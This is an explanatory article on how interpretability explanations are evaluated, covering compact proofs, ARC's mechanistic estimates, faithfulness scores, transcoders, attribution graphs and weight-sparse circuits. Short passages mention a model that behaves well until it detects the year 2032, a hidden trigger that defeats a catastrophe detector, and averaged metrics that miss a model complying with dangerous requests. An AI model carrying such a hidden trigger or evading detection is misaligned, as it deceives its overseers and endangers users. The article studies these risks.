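The attention scores show why the bounds get so much worse. Multiplying four matrices produces a table of these scores, one for every pair of last number and attended number. One pattern, roughly "larger numbers score higher", accounts for nearly all of the table. Its singular value, which measures its strength, is about 7,440 in the model studied most closely, and the next largest is under 15.

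Multiplying the matrices in full is expensive, so a shorter proof tries to avoid it. It separates the main patterns from each matrix, computes their effect exactly and then puts a limit on the product of the four leftover matrices. What matters is how far two entries in the same row of that product can differ, because this limits how much the leftovers can shift attention from one number to another. Topos Institute's *Compact Proofs* (2024), slides from a later talk by Gross, compares four ways to find a limit:

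| Method | Limit on the difference |
| --- | --- |
| Multiply everything out and measure the difference | 1.8 |
| Multiply everything out and double the largest entry | 2.0 |
| Multiply some of the matrices and assume the worst about the rest | 5.7 |
| Assume the worst at every product | 97 |

The first figure is the true value. The attention score rises by about 7 from one number to the next, so a difference of 1.8 is about a quarter of a step. With a difference of 97, a number 13 below the largest could get more attention than the largest.

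Each entry in these matrix products is a sum of 32 terms. If the terms have random signs, most of them cancel, so 32 terms of size 1 typically add up to about 6 or −6. In the worst case, they all have the same sign and the sum has size 32. Unless someone can prove that the terms cancel, the bound has to allow for 32, and the next multiplication starts from that overestimate. A method that needs even less computation, which multiplies together a single measure of size for each matrix, gives a bound of 2,732.

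Replacing the 5.7 method with the 97 method lowers guaranteed accuracy from 63.5% to 29.3%, even though the model, the proposed mechanism and the low-compute treatment of the direct path stay the same.

The leftovers may not be pure noise, though. When Gross and colleagues replaced the leftovers' entries with random ones of similar size, the largest difference within a row was about 1.3, and the real value is roughly four standard deviations higher. The errors are bigger for larger numbers. Gross and colleagues suspect this comes from training, because when the largest number is high, the next largest tends to be further below it, so the task requires less precision.

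They also suspect that there is often no short explanation of why errors do not build up. If so, better interpretability would not fix the problem, and the bounds could get much worse with every layer. The Topos slides list growth with the number of layers as an open problem, along with three possible remedies for noise: fine-tuning the model to remove it, estimating its effect by sampling, and using heuristic arguments. Heuristic arguments lead to mechanistic estimates, which do not come with a guarantee.

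### An MLP that adds on a clock

Max-of-4 has no MLP, which would make the problem harder. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies a one-layer transformer whose MLP has 512 ReLU neurons. The model adds two numbers modulo 59, like adding hours on a 59-hour clock, and gets all 59² = 3,481 inputs right. Earlier researchers had found that the network represents numbers as waves and that the MLP doubles their frequency, but they established the doubling by running every input.

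Yip and colleagues found that the MLP approximates an integral. Let a and b be the inputs, c a possible answer and k a multiple of 2π/59. Then

∫ ReLU(cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)) cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c)),

where φ runs from −π to π. The right-hand side is greatest when c is the correct answer, because the cosine is then 1. Each neuron has its own value of φ and supplies one rectangle under the curve, so adding up the neurons gives roughly the area. The network uses a few values of k, with a separate group of neurons for each.

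To bound the error, they split ReLU(x) into x/2 and |x|/2. The first part is linear and easy to handle exactly. For the second, the relevant curve is never steeper than 2, so across the width of a neuron's rectangle it stays close to its height at that neuron's φ. This limits the error for every a, b and c at once. The calculation goes through the neurons once instead of running the MLP on every pair of inputs.

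In Yip and colleagues' main model, the proved limit on the error was between 48% and 70% of the integral's average size, depending on k. The true error was between 3% and 5%, and a trivial argument gives a limit of 85%. Using the mechanism therefore improves the proved limit, but leaves it far above the true error. Yip and colleagues attribute this difference to rectangles that overlap in some places and leave gaps in others. The resulting errors partly cancel, but the researchers know of no computationally efficient way to prove how much.

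The result is also narrower than the one for Max-of-4, because it bounds the error of one step and gives no lower bound on the model's accuracy. The integral leaves out a weaker second frequency in most neurons, which helps the model when the main signal is faint. But the pattern isn't unique to one network. Of 151 models trained from different seeds, 100 had neurons whose main input and output frequencies all matched. In those 100 models, 82% of the neuron groups had a true error under 10%, and the median proved limit on the error for these groups was 40%.

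### Proofs for larger models

Both studies are limited to one layer. The largest model in them, the modular-addition transformer, has roughly 200,000 weights, and its proof covers only the MLP. The proofs of overall accuracy apply to the much smaller Max-of-K models. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) write that nobody yet knows how to get informative bounds for much larger models.

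More recent work has tried to make the proofs easier to write. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) notes that researchers have so far written them by hand, including for networks that learn group operations, and calls this the key bottleneck for larger models. It proposes starting from a crosscoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into features shared across layers. Since the features are shared, a proof might not need a separate argument for each layer. But the paper leaves the formal proof to future work.

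Automation could remove the labour of writing proofs, but it wouldn't by itself stop errors from compounding. A machine-written proof that assumes the worst case at each matrix product gives the same figure, 97, as a handwritten proof that makes the same assumption.

### Proof length as a measure of understanding

In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (2025), Gross recalls that the project began as an attempt to prove things about neural networks and became a way to grade explanations. According to Gross's seminar slides, "I ran the model" is a perfect explanation if only faithfulness is measured, but a measure that also counts length can penalise it. On this view, an explanation is better if it leads to a tighter bound with the same amount of computation, or to the same bound with less.

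The Max-of-4 results give this some support. Gross and colleagues count how many free numbers each proof leaves for the computation to fill in, and call this count the proof's unexplained dimensionality. It falls from about 2³⁰ for the proof that runs every input to 2¹⁴ for the cubic proof and 2¹² or 2¹³ for the shorter ones. Among proofs that treat the attention scores as a single pattern, the bounds also tend to be tighter for models in which that pattern is more dominant. But even for the type of proof where this relationship is clearest, differences in dominance account for only 41% of the variation in the bounds.

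Across all the proofs, those that use more understanding of the model tend to give worse bounds, which is awkward for this measure. Gross and colleagues reply that a shorter description of a model usually loses some detail, so the fair comparison is between proofs of similar length. That seems right, but it means we can't judge an explanation by its bound alone. A weak bound is also ambiguous, because the researchers may have missed part of the mechanism, or what they left unexplained may be noise with no mechanism behind it.

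A proof can also get shorter without anyone learning much. For example, a standard matrix calculation finds the dominant pattern in the attention scores, and the proof works whether or not anyone notices that the pattern tracks the size of the numbers. Gross and colleagues acknowledge this and say their proofs led to no qualitatively new insights about the models.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi still consider compact proofs a promising way to evaluate explanations, because such proofs reward accuracy and simplicity together. But they regard how to measure simplicity as an open question. The number of operations is one candidate, though it doesn't always match what a person finds simple. The cubic proof takes about 16 times as many operations as the sub-cubic one, yet its central idea fits in a paragraph, while the sub-cubic proof needs gaps, groups and several bounding tricks.

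## Estimating behaviour from the weights when a proof is too weak

A compact proof makes worst-case assumptions about errors, and these compound even when the real errors mostly cancel. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposes assuming typical errors instead. This gives a mechanistic estimate, which is a figure for the model's accuracy or loss deduced from the weights, with no guarantee that it is right.

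ARC's *AlgZoo*, which presents a collection of tiny trained models as test cases, treats such an estimate as the explanation itself. On this view, explaining why a model performs well means deducing its approximate performance from its structure.

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but one ARC researcher gives a working rule, which is never to assume that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. ARC's *Competing with sampling* illustrates the rule with a model that reads n bits. Suppose a rough argument puts the model's average output at 0, but it outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tested. Sampling would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimate counts only the 100 known cases, which gives 100/2ⁿ, or practically 0 if n is large. If the model does always output 1, ARC expects a structural reason for this, and a mechanistic estimate of 1 has to use that reason.

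### Two ways to grade an estimate

Crude mechanistic estimates are easy to produce. For example, one could estimate that a model choosing between ten answers is right 10% of the time. ARC therefore grades estimates, either by comparing them with sampling or by a method called surprise accounting.

Suppose there is enough computing time to run a model N times. Averaging its output over N random inputs gives an expected squared error of V/N, where V is the variance of the output. The matching sampling principle is ARC's conjecture that deduction can always do at least as well. For every architecture there should be an estimator, and for every setting of the weights an explanation not much longer than the weights, such that the estimator reads both and achieves

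squared error ≤ V/N

in about the time that N runs would take.

For example, suppose a circuit reads 100 bits but its output depends only on the first ten. Given an explanation that shows this, running the circuit once for each of the 1,024 settings of those ten bits gives the exact average, while 1,024 random samples would still leave some error. The estimator may run the model, as long as it doesn't treat those runs as representative of the rest.

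As stated so far, the conjecture has a loophole, because the explanation could contain the answer. ARC closes it by splitting the input into two parts. The estimator has to average over one part while the other is fixed at a random value, and its error has to be small on average over those values. A short explanation can't list the answer for every fixed value. Another version of the conjecture requires an algorithm that builds the explanation during training and takes no longer than the training does. This version matters more in practice because an explanation is of little use if nobody can find it.

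Surprise accounting measures how much luck an explanation leaves unexplained. Passing a check that had a 50% chance of success adds one bit of surprise, and passing one with a chance of 1 in 2,048 adds 11 bits. The total also includes any surprise that remains about the model's accuracy once the explanation is known. ARC counts a model as fully understood if this total is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation that training used to select the model.

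### A model with ten parameters

The smallest model that ARC works through is a recurrent network with two hidden neurons, u and v, and ten weights. It reads two numbers, x₀ and then x₁, and updates its hidden neurons with the same weights at each step. It should output the position of the second-largest number, which here is the smaller one.

ARC first rescales the neurons, which leaves the output unchanged and turns the two input weights into 1 and −1. After the first number, u = ReLU(x₀) and v = ReLU(−x₀). After the second number, the new values are

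- u′ = ReLU(x₁ − au + bv)
- v′ = ReLU(−x₁ + cu − dv)

In the trained model, a and d are between 0 and 1, while b and c are at least 1. Let Δ be the logit for "the second number is smaller" minus the logit for "the first number is smaller". The output weights give Δ = Qv′ − Pu′, where P and Q are positive. The model is right if Δ is positive when x₁ is below x₀ and negative when x₁ is above x₀.

Each ReLU is either active or zero, so Δ is piecewise linear. It has six pieces:

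| x₀ | x₁ | Active neurons | Δ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| positive | above cx₀ | u′ | Pa·x₀ − P·x₁ |
| positive | between ax₀ and cx₀ | u′ and v′ | (Pa + Qc)·x₀ − (P + Q)·x₁ |
| positive | below ax₀ | v′ | Qc·x₀ − Q·x₁ |
| negative | above dx₀ | u′ | Pb·x₀ − P·x₁ |
| negative | between bx₀ and dx₀ | u′ and v′ | (Pb + Qd)·x₀ − (P + Q)·x₁ |
| negative | below bx₀ | v′ | Qd·x₀ − Q·x₁ |

The model is right wherever only one neuron is active. Where only u′ is active, Δ is negative and x₁ is greater than x₀, and where only v′ is active, Δ is positive and x₁ is less than x₀. Errors can occur only in the two regions where both neurons are active, which contain the line x₀ = x₁.

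The model would be perfect in those regions if the coefficients of x₀ and x₁ had the same size, because Δ would then be a multiple of x₀ − x₁. Training brought their sizes to within about 1 part in 2,048 of each other, so the line where the model changes its answer is tilted away from x₀ = x₁ by about 1/4,096 of a radian in each region.

The inputs come from a standard Gaussian distribution, which is equally dense in every direction from the origin, so the error rate is the share of a full circle that lies between the two lines. The lines enclose two slivers of 1/4,096 radian each. Together these make up 1/2,048 of a radian out of 2π, or about 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the error rate that ARC measured. Sampling would need tens of thousands of runs for similar precision, while this calculation takes a few operations.

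ARC's tally of surprise is as follows:

| Check | Bits |
| --- | --- |
| The signs of all ten weights, and whether each of a, b, c and d is above or below 1 | 14 |
| Which coefficient is larger in each of the four regions with one active neuron | 4 |
| Near-equality of the coefficients in the two regions with both neurons active | 22 |
| The model's accuracy, given all of the above | about 0 |
| Total | about 40 |

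(The four comparisons in the second row already follow from the ranges of a, b, c and d, so a stricter tally would be about 36.)

ARC thinks 40 bits plausibly matches the optimisation that went into the model, since training probably had to make those coefficients nearly equal. ARC judged this match rather than measuring it, so "full understanding" is less precise than the tally suggests.

ARC also used the analysis to build a perfect model by hand. If a, b, c and d are all 1, then u′ = ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and v′ = ReLU(x₀ − x₁), and the model always picks the smaller number. For the trained model, calculating the coefficients exactly would give the error rate up to rounding, so an estimate differs little from a proof at this size. But the number of linear pieces grows exponentially with depth, and checking each one would soon add more bits of surprise than the weights contain.

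### Models with 32 and 432 parameters

The next model has four hidden neurons and 32 weights, reads three numbers, and is right 98.5% of the time. ARC used approximate symmetries between the model's parts to avoid checking every region, which produced two estimates that need different amounts of computation. The method is about as efficient as sampling. ARC thinks it more or less fully understands this model, though it is less sure than for the ten-parameter one. A version built by hand from the analysis is 99.99% accurate.

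The 432-parameter model has 16 hidden neurons, takes ten numbers as input and is 95.3% accurate. ARC looked for groups of neurons that receive little input from the rest, and found two neurons that track the maximum. One holds roughly the largest number so far, not counting the latest, and the other holds the amount by which the latest number raised the maximum. Three more neurons each hold a maximum minus the latest number, where the maximum leaves out either one particular earlier number or none.

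The maximum of all the numbers except one is useful for this task. It equals the overall maximum unless the omitted number is the largest, in which case it equals the second-largest. ARC built a network by hand that computes all ten such maxima with 22 hidden neurons and is 99% accurate.

The handmade network shows one way to solve the task, but it doesn't explain why the trained network, which has fewer neurons, is right 95.3% of the time. ARC's account covers five of the trained network's 16 neurons, and most of the others have dense connections that don't separate into neat groups. ARC also couldn't match most of the trained neurons to neurons in its own design, and it didn't work out how the approximations affect accuracy.

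ARC has challenged other researchers to estimate this model's accuracy as efficiently as sampling does. An estimate from 10,000 sampled runs would typically be off by about 0.2 percentage points. Another method given the same computing time could come that close once by luck, so ARC suggests adding noise to the weights and averaging the method's squared error over many altered models.

At least two people have since analysed the model in more depth. One fitted the inputs to four neurons with a formula based on the two largest numbers so far and the time since the largest appeared. The formula fitted closely (R² = 0.992), but the analysis left ten neurons unexamined and only partly traced the pattern to the weights. Another, Keane, sorted the neurons into groups, including "comparators" and "wave neurons", and then treated the computation as linear for a given pattern of active neurons. Keane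 was unsure whether this met ARC's requirements. Both attempts describe more of the mechanism than ARC did, but fitting observed activations is a kind of sampling, and a mechanistic estimate would have to derive the pattern from the weights.

### Wide networks with random weights

ARC has had more success with untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) shows how to estimate the average output of an MLP with a particular set of random weights over Gaussian inputs, without running the MLP on any of them.

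The average output of a neuron in the first layer is simple to calculate. A weighted sum of independent standard Gaussian inputs is also Gaussian, and its variance is the sum of the squared weights. If that variance is 1, the average of the ReLU's output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.40.

Later layers add up ReLU outputs, which are not Gaussian. In a wide network each sum has many terms, so it is still nearly Gaussian, and the method, called cumulant propagation, keeps track of the difference. Cumulants are summary statistics of a distribution. Those of order one are the means, those of order two are the variances and covariances, and the higher ones are all zero if the distribution is Gaussian. The algorithm keeps the cumulants up to some order K and updates them layer by layer:

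1. At a matrix multiplication, it combines the cumulants using the weights. This step adds no new error.
2. At an activation function, it replaces the function with a short series of polynomials and calculates approximate cumulants of the result.
3. At the output, it returns the first cumulant, which is the estimated mean.

The approximation works less well for terms that involve the same neuron more than once, because a neuron's variance doesn't shrink as the network gets wider, while its covariance with other neurons does. Wu and colleagues handle these terms separately. With this and a related correction, the mean squared error falls in proportion to 1/nᴷ, where n is the width. Otherwise, the error stops falling as the network gets wider.

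They prove that their best algorithm needs n times less computation than sampling, up to a constant factor, when the activation functions are polynomial, the depth is fixed and the target error is small enough. The proof concerns the average error over random networks, so the estimate for any one network could still be far off.

ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* tests the algorithm on ReLU networks of width 256. The best versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and by a factor of 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, they did worse than sampling once K reached 4. These figures count arithmetic operations. In running time, the algorithms are often slower than sampling, which the paper attributes to code that nobody has tried to optimise for the hardware.

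### Rare events

The advantage is greatest for rare events, which are also the main reason ARC wants such estimates. A model may fail too rarely for any test to catch it, then fail much more often when conditions change. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves well until it detects that the year is 2032.

N samples are too few to measure a probability far below 1/N, because the event usually won't occur in any of them. To test their method, Wu and colleagues changed the network's last activation function so that the average output became the probability of crossing a high threshold. Using about as much computation as N = 5,695 samples, their algorithm had a relative error under 30% for probabilities 100 times lower than 1/N, or roughly 2 in a million. It beat every alternative they tried until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times lower than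 1/N.

Developers might also use estimates of a dangerous event's probability to train a model to avoid it, even if the event never occurs in the training samples. Ordinary training can't do this. As a first test, Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one. This worked, though slightly less efficiently than ordinary training.

### Deeper and trained networks

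In 2026 ARC and the contest platform AIcrowd offered prizes for better estimates of the output of random MLPs. Contestants could use any method, including sampling. The first prize round used networks 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep, and AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the best methods tended to be variations of sampling.

*A technique census of Phase 1*, a participant's survey of the published entries, traces much of the problem to depth. The advantage of the third-order cumulant method fell from a factor of 46 at four layers to 1.3 at 32, where the method was also unstable. Some contestants used deduction within a sampling method. One team cancelled some of the sampling noise with an estimate of the activations at layer 6, improving the result by a factor of 2.4. The survey doesn't cover the leaders' methods because they published nothing.

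For the second round, which closed on 17 October 2026, the organisers used wider (1,024 neurons) and shallower (16 layers) networks to make cumulant methods more competitive. *Everything we tried*, by 504aldo, describes a third-order cumulant method that ranked about tenth on the public leaderboard. That ranking was provisional because the prizes depend on a rerun with new networks.

Trained networks remain harder to handle. Cumulant propagation works because random weights make the high-order cumulants small, but training can make particular ones large. ARC expects the algorithm to need "advice" about which cumulants to track, updated at each training step. ARC reports substantial progress, but not a full solution, for networks with one very wide hidden layer in which only the second layer of weights is trained. The ARC researcher who gave the working rule for "mechanistic" writes that ARC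 doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial case of turning learned structure into advice, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

So far, the successes on trained networks are the ten-parameter model and, less certainly, the 32-parameter one. The random networks are far larger, but their computations were not learned in training. They test whether an estimator works on unstructured weights, which is necessary for the larger goal, but most interpretability researchers want to explain what a network has learned.

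### What an estimate can and can't support

An estimate can give a useful figure when the only available proof gives an uninformative one. ARC describes a detector that reports a catastrophe only if three conditions all hold. If the conditions are independent and each has a one-in-a-million probability, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about 3 million samples, whereas observing one catastrophe would take around 10¹⁸.

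The same example shows how an estimate can fail. If a single hidden trigger causes all three conditions, the true probability is one in a million, which is a trillion times higher than the estimate. A valid proof could not understate the risk like this, because it would have to establish independence or allow for the worst case. The researcher at ARC accepts that an estimator can perform terribly when its assumptions are false. ARC hopes that every such failure has a structural cause that someone could add to the explanation.

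The matching sampling principle also does not require the estimator to check the explanation. ARC argues that some facts about a model, such as an unlucky choice of weights, may have no short proof even though an algorithm with access to the training process could report them. A reviewer who sees only the finished model and its explanation would have to trust whoever produced the explanation. Access to the training process also matters because most cryptographers think it is possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that no efficient analysis of the code reveals more than its inputs and outputs would.

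An estimate of average accuracy also doesn't identify the inputs on which the model is right. The compact proofs for Max-of-4 identify such inputs in part of the domain, so they support an exact claim there. ARC's estimates are global in that they average over the whole input distribution, but they aren't exact for any particular input.

ARC calls its approach "ambitious" and "mechanistic", but perhaps not "interpretability". It is ambitious because it aims to use all of a model's structure to estimate any quantity of interest, and mechanistic because the estimates come from deduction. But ARC expects that the explanation of a large network could be as long as the network and just as hard for a person to read. An algorithm would take the explanation as input and return a number. That could be enough to estimate how often a model fails, but not to understand why it gave a particular answer.

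## Measuring what an approximate explanation of a large model leaves out

Nobody has yet scaled compact proofs or mechanistic estimates to a full-sized language model. To judge an explanation of part of such a model, researchers usually replace a component with the explanation's version of it, or ablate everything outside a proposed circuit, and measure how much the model's behaviour changes. The size of the change roughly measures what the explanation leaves out.

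### Scores for a replacement

One score looks only at the component. If y is the component's real output, ŷ the explanation's version and ȳ the average output, then the fraction of variance unexplained is

average of |y − ŷ|² ÷ average of |y − ȳ|².

A score of 0 is perfect, and a score of 1 is no better than always predicting the average.

A second score is how much the average loss rises after the swap, where the loss on each token is now −ln of the probability the model gave it. Some papers report perplexity instead, which is e raised to the power of the average loss.

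Output agreement compares the altered network's predictions with the original network's instead of with the text. One measure is the share of positions in the text where both networks rank the same token first. Another is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which uses the probabilities of all possible next tokens. If the original network gives each of these tokens a probability p and the altered network gives it q, the KL divergence is the sum of p ln(p/q) over all of them. It is 0 only if the two networks give identical probabilities.

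Comparing the two networks' losses can give a different result from comparing their answers. Suppose the original network is right on the first half of a test and wrong on the second, and the altered network does the reverse with the same confidence. Their overall loss is the same, even though they give different answers to every question.

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, call a circuit faithful if ablating everything outside it preserves the model's behaviour. But Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, found that seemingly minor changes to the ablation method can change a circuit's faithfulness score a lot.

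All these scores are usually averages, and an average can hide a complete failure on rare inputs. Suppose that one token in 10,000 begins a reply to a dangerous request. The original model gives a refusal 99% probability and compliance 1%, and the altered network has these the wrong way round. On all other text the two are nearly identical:

| | Share of tokens | KL divergence | Same top token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
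| Ordinary text | 99.99% | 0.0100 | 100% |
| Replies to dangerous requests | 0.01% | 4.5 | 0% |
| All text | 100% | 0.0104 | 99.99% |

An explanation that was as accurate on the refusals as on everything else would score 0.0100 instead of 0.0104. Nobody would choose between the two explanations based on such a small difference, even though one describes a model that refuses dangerous requests and the other describes a model that complies.

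### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts. The usual hypothesis is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads each concept over many of them, which researchers call superposition. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to undo this. It rewrites an activation vector a as a combination of features from a large dictionary, with only a few active at a time:

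a = x₁d₁ + x₂d₂ + … + ε.

Each d is the fixed direction of one feature, and each x is the strength of that feature on the current input. *What is the functional role of SAE errors?* defines the error term ε as the difference between the real activation and the reconstruction. Anyone can calculate ε for a given input, but it comes with no interpretation.

Unlike an autoencoder, which describes the activations at one point in the network, a transcoder describes a step of computation. In Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda's *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), a transcoder approximates an MLP layer with a wider layer in which few units are active at once. The remainder is the difference between the MLP's output and the transcoder's output.

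Research in 2024 suggested that these errors are not harmless noise. Wes Gurnee found that feeding an autoencoder's reconstructions back into GPT-2 small changed the model's predictions more than random errors of the same size did. Joshua Engels and colleagues then found that a linear function of the original activation could predict about half of the error, which would be impossible if the error were pure noise.

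A low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee similar behaviour either. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) compared transcoders with the model's own neurons, keeping only the 50 or so most active neurons in a layer. On Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google, the neurons did badly at first, with a fraction of variance unexplained above 1. After Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a single linear map to correct the layer's output, the neurons had a lower KL divergence than the transcoders, though they still left far more variance unexplained. Extra correction terms reduced the unexplained variance but not the KL divergence.

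Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of what transcoders learn improves reconstruction but doesn't matter to the model's behaviour. The comparison somewhat favours the neurons, because their correction was partly optimised for KL divergence, while transcoders usually train on reconstruction alone. But it shows that scores based on reconstruction and on the model's behaviour can rank the same explanations in opposite orders.

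Many transcoder features also closely match a single neuron. In the late layers of Gemma 3 models, these features made up 58% to 83% of all feature activations, depending on model size. The other features varied more between training runs with different random seeds, so researchers should be more cautious about treating them as parts of the model.

Transcoders did better than neurons on specific concepts such as two-word phrases. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked at the text that activated each chosen unit most strongly. It contained the right phrase 75.6% of the time for transcoder features and almost never for neurons. The neurons still scored almost as well as the transcoder features on phrase detection, with an average of 0.988 out of 1, even though no neuron stood for the phrase.

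### Circuit tracing and its error nodes

Ameisen and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder to replace a model's MLPs. Each of its features reads from one layer and can write to every later one. Its reconstruction error was about 11.5% for the 18-layer model, with 88 features active per token, and 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model, with 235 active per token. Even with the lower error, the 18-layer model with its MLPs replaced predicted the same next token as the original only 50% of the time. Errors in early layers change the inputs to later ones, and the transcoder was not trained on such altered inputs.

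Agreement also depends on the prompts. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for a replacement of a model with 0.6 billion parameters, on sets of 50 prompts for each stage of the task it studies. This doesn't show that the replacement is better than the one Ameisen and colleagues built at Anthropic, because they left out the prompts on which the original model was most confident.

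Ameisen and colleagues draw an attribution graph from the local replacement model, which is exact on a single prompt because it includes error terms. The graph shows how the active features influence one another and the output. Error terms appear as nodes that affect other nodes but have no inputs, so a reader can see where the explanation stops.

Two scores measure how much the graph relies on error nodes. The completeness score is the average share of each node's input that doesn't come from error nodes, with influential nodes counting for more. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that starts at the prompt rather than at an error node. If errors supply 20% of the input at every step and the path from prompt to output has three steps, completeness is 0.8, but the replacement score is 0.8³, about 0.51.

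In one example from Ameisen and colleagues, the completeness score was 0.80 and the replacement score was 0.61. Separate transcoders for each layer scored nearly as high on completeness for the same prompt, at 0.78, but only 0.37 on replacement. People also rarely read the full graph. The default pruning cuts the number of nodes about tenfold and lowers completeness by about 20%, so the pruned graph leaves out more than the error nodes represent.

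Error nodes can make up most of the graph on unusual prompts. In one case, a user asked for a password-stealing macro in scrambled letters, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal. Safety researchers would particularly want an explanation of this refusal, but a prompt like this would hardly affect the average error over ordinary text.

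The graphs also treat the attention patterns as fixed. When Haiku answered a multiple-choice question with "B", the graph showed information flowing from the option labelled B but not how the model had picked that option. The error nodes don't capture this gap, because the graphs leave out how the attention patterns are computed.

The local replacement model also stops matching the original exactly once someone changes an activation. When the same change was applied to both models, its effects one layer later pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction) but had a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The gap grew considerably over further layers, and larger dictionaries made errors in the size of the effect worse.

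Several groups have since rebuilt the method for open models, and according to Neuronpedia, a platform for exploring model features, they reproduced many of the original findings. But *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) identifies a failure that no error term reveals. The study uses a hand-built network that computes "(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)", where XOR means that exactly one of the two is true and each input is 1 or −1. The network works in two steps:

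1. Four neurons in the first layer compute e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1), g = ReLU(c − d − 1) and h = ReLU(d − c − 1). One of e and f is 1 if a and b differ, and one of g and h is 1 if c and d differ.
2. A neuron in the second layer computes ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1), which is 1 only if both pairs differ.

A cross-layer transcoder reproduced both layers with no remainder on all 16 inputs. But it had no active features in the second layer. Its first-layer features worked as a lookup table that wrote the final answer directly, so the transcoder left out the step from e, f, g and h to the answer.

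Training encourages this shortcut because it penalises active features but adds little to the penalty when an existing feature writes to more layers. The penalty depends on the length of the feature's output vectors joined into one, and writing equally strongly to four layers instead of one only doubles that length.

The study's longer write-up reports evidence of the same effect in real models. In GPT-2 small, the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while transcoders trained for single layers did not show this pattern. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the influence on the output came from the first two layers' features. This evidence is indirect because nobody knows these models' true circuits.

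### Transformers trained to have few connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried to make the model itself easier to explain. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained small transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

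They then looked for a circuit for each of 20 simple tasks, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. They used an optimiser to search for the fewest nodes (single neurons or channels) that could do the task with an average loss of 0.15, while every other node stayed fixed at its average over the training data. That loss is equivalent to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. At the same loss, circuits in the sparse models were roughly one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary dense models.

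The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron in the first MLP layer detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where that value determines the closing mark.

A correct prediction about how the unpruned model handles new inputs is stronger evidence for a circuit than a low loss on the inputs used to find it. Gao and colleagues tested a circuit for closing nested lists this way. The circuit measures nesting depth by averaging a bracket signal over all the tokens so far, so the signal should weaken as a list gets longer. They predicted that the unpruned model would close long nested lists wrongly, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake.

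Each circuit still covers one narrow task. The quotation-mark circuit uses only 9 of the 41 connections its main components have to the rest of the network. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can be interpreted one at a time.

Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to match the most capable models. To explain an existing dense model, they trained a sparse one alongside it, with linear "bridges" to translate activations between the two. Changing the sparse model's quotation-mark signal then changed the dense model's answer. These results are preliminary.

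*Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the main experiment on English text and again found small, readable circuits. Drori then tried the pruning method on a nonsense task, in which the model should continue a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was more than 95% accurate. The sensible version, choosing "he" or "she", took about 10 nodes. Pruning can therefore produce a circuit for a task the model never learned to do.

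Drori also tested sentences of the form "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him". In the prompts used for pruning, the two people always had different genders, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the first name or by choosing the opposite of the second. On new prompts with two people of the same gender, the full model gave the right pronoun a probability of 81% on average, so it must mostly have matched the first name. But many of the 77 pruning runs that met the target loss produced circuits that gave the right pronoun a probability near 0.

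Drori set ablated nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their averages. Using zero gave smaller circuits but may have made the problem worse. The results are evidence against the pruning method, but they don't show that sparse training is a mistake. In a reply to Drori's post, a researcher who works on parameter decomposition suggests that, with so many nodes to choose from, an optimiser can select ablations whose side effects cancel out to give the desired answer. The researcher recommends instead ablating random subsets of the nodes, or subsets chosen to cause damage.

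### Splitting the weights into parts

Parameter decomposition tests its explanations in this way. It splits each weight matrix W into many simple parts, each reading one direction in the activations and writing to another. In the full version, the parts must add up to W, so the network with every part switched on matches the original on every input. This match is exact and global, but it is only arithmetic. The explanation is the further claim that only a few parts are needed on any given input, and that the others could be switched off, in any combination, without changing the output. That claim holds only approximately.

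The largest model with a full decomposition is a transformer with four blocks and 28 million parameters, not counting its token embeddings. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, reduce the cost by explaining only selected inputs. They write each matrix as

W′ = m₁P₁ + m₂P₂ + … + m_Δ(W − P₁ − P₂ − …),

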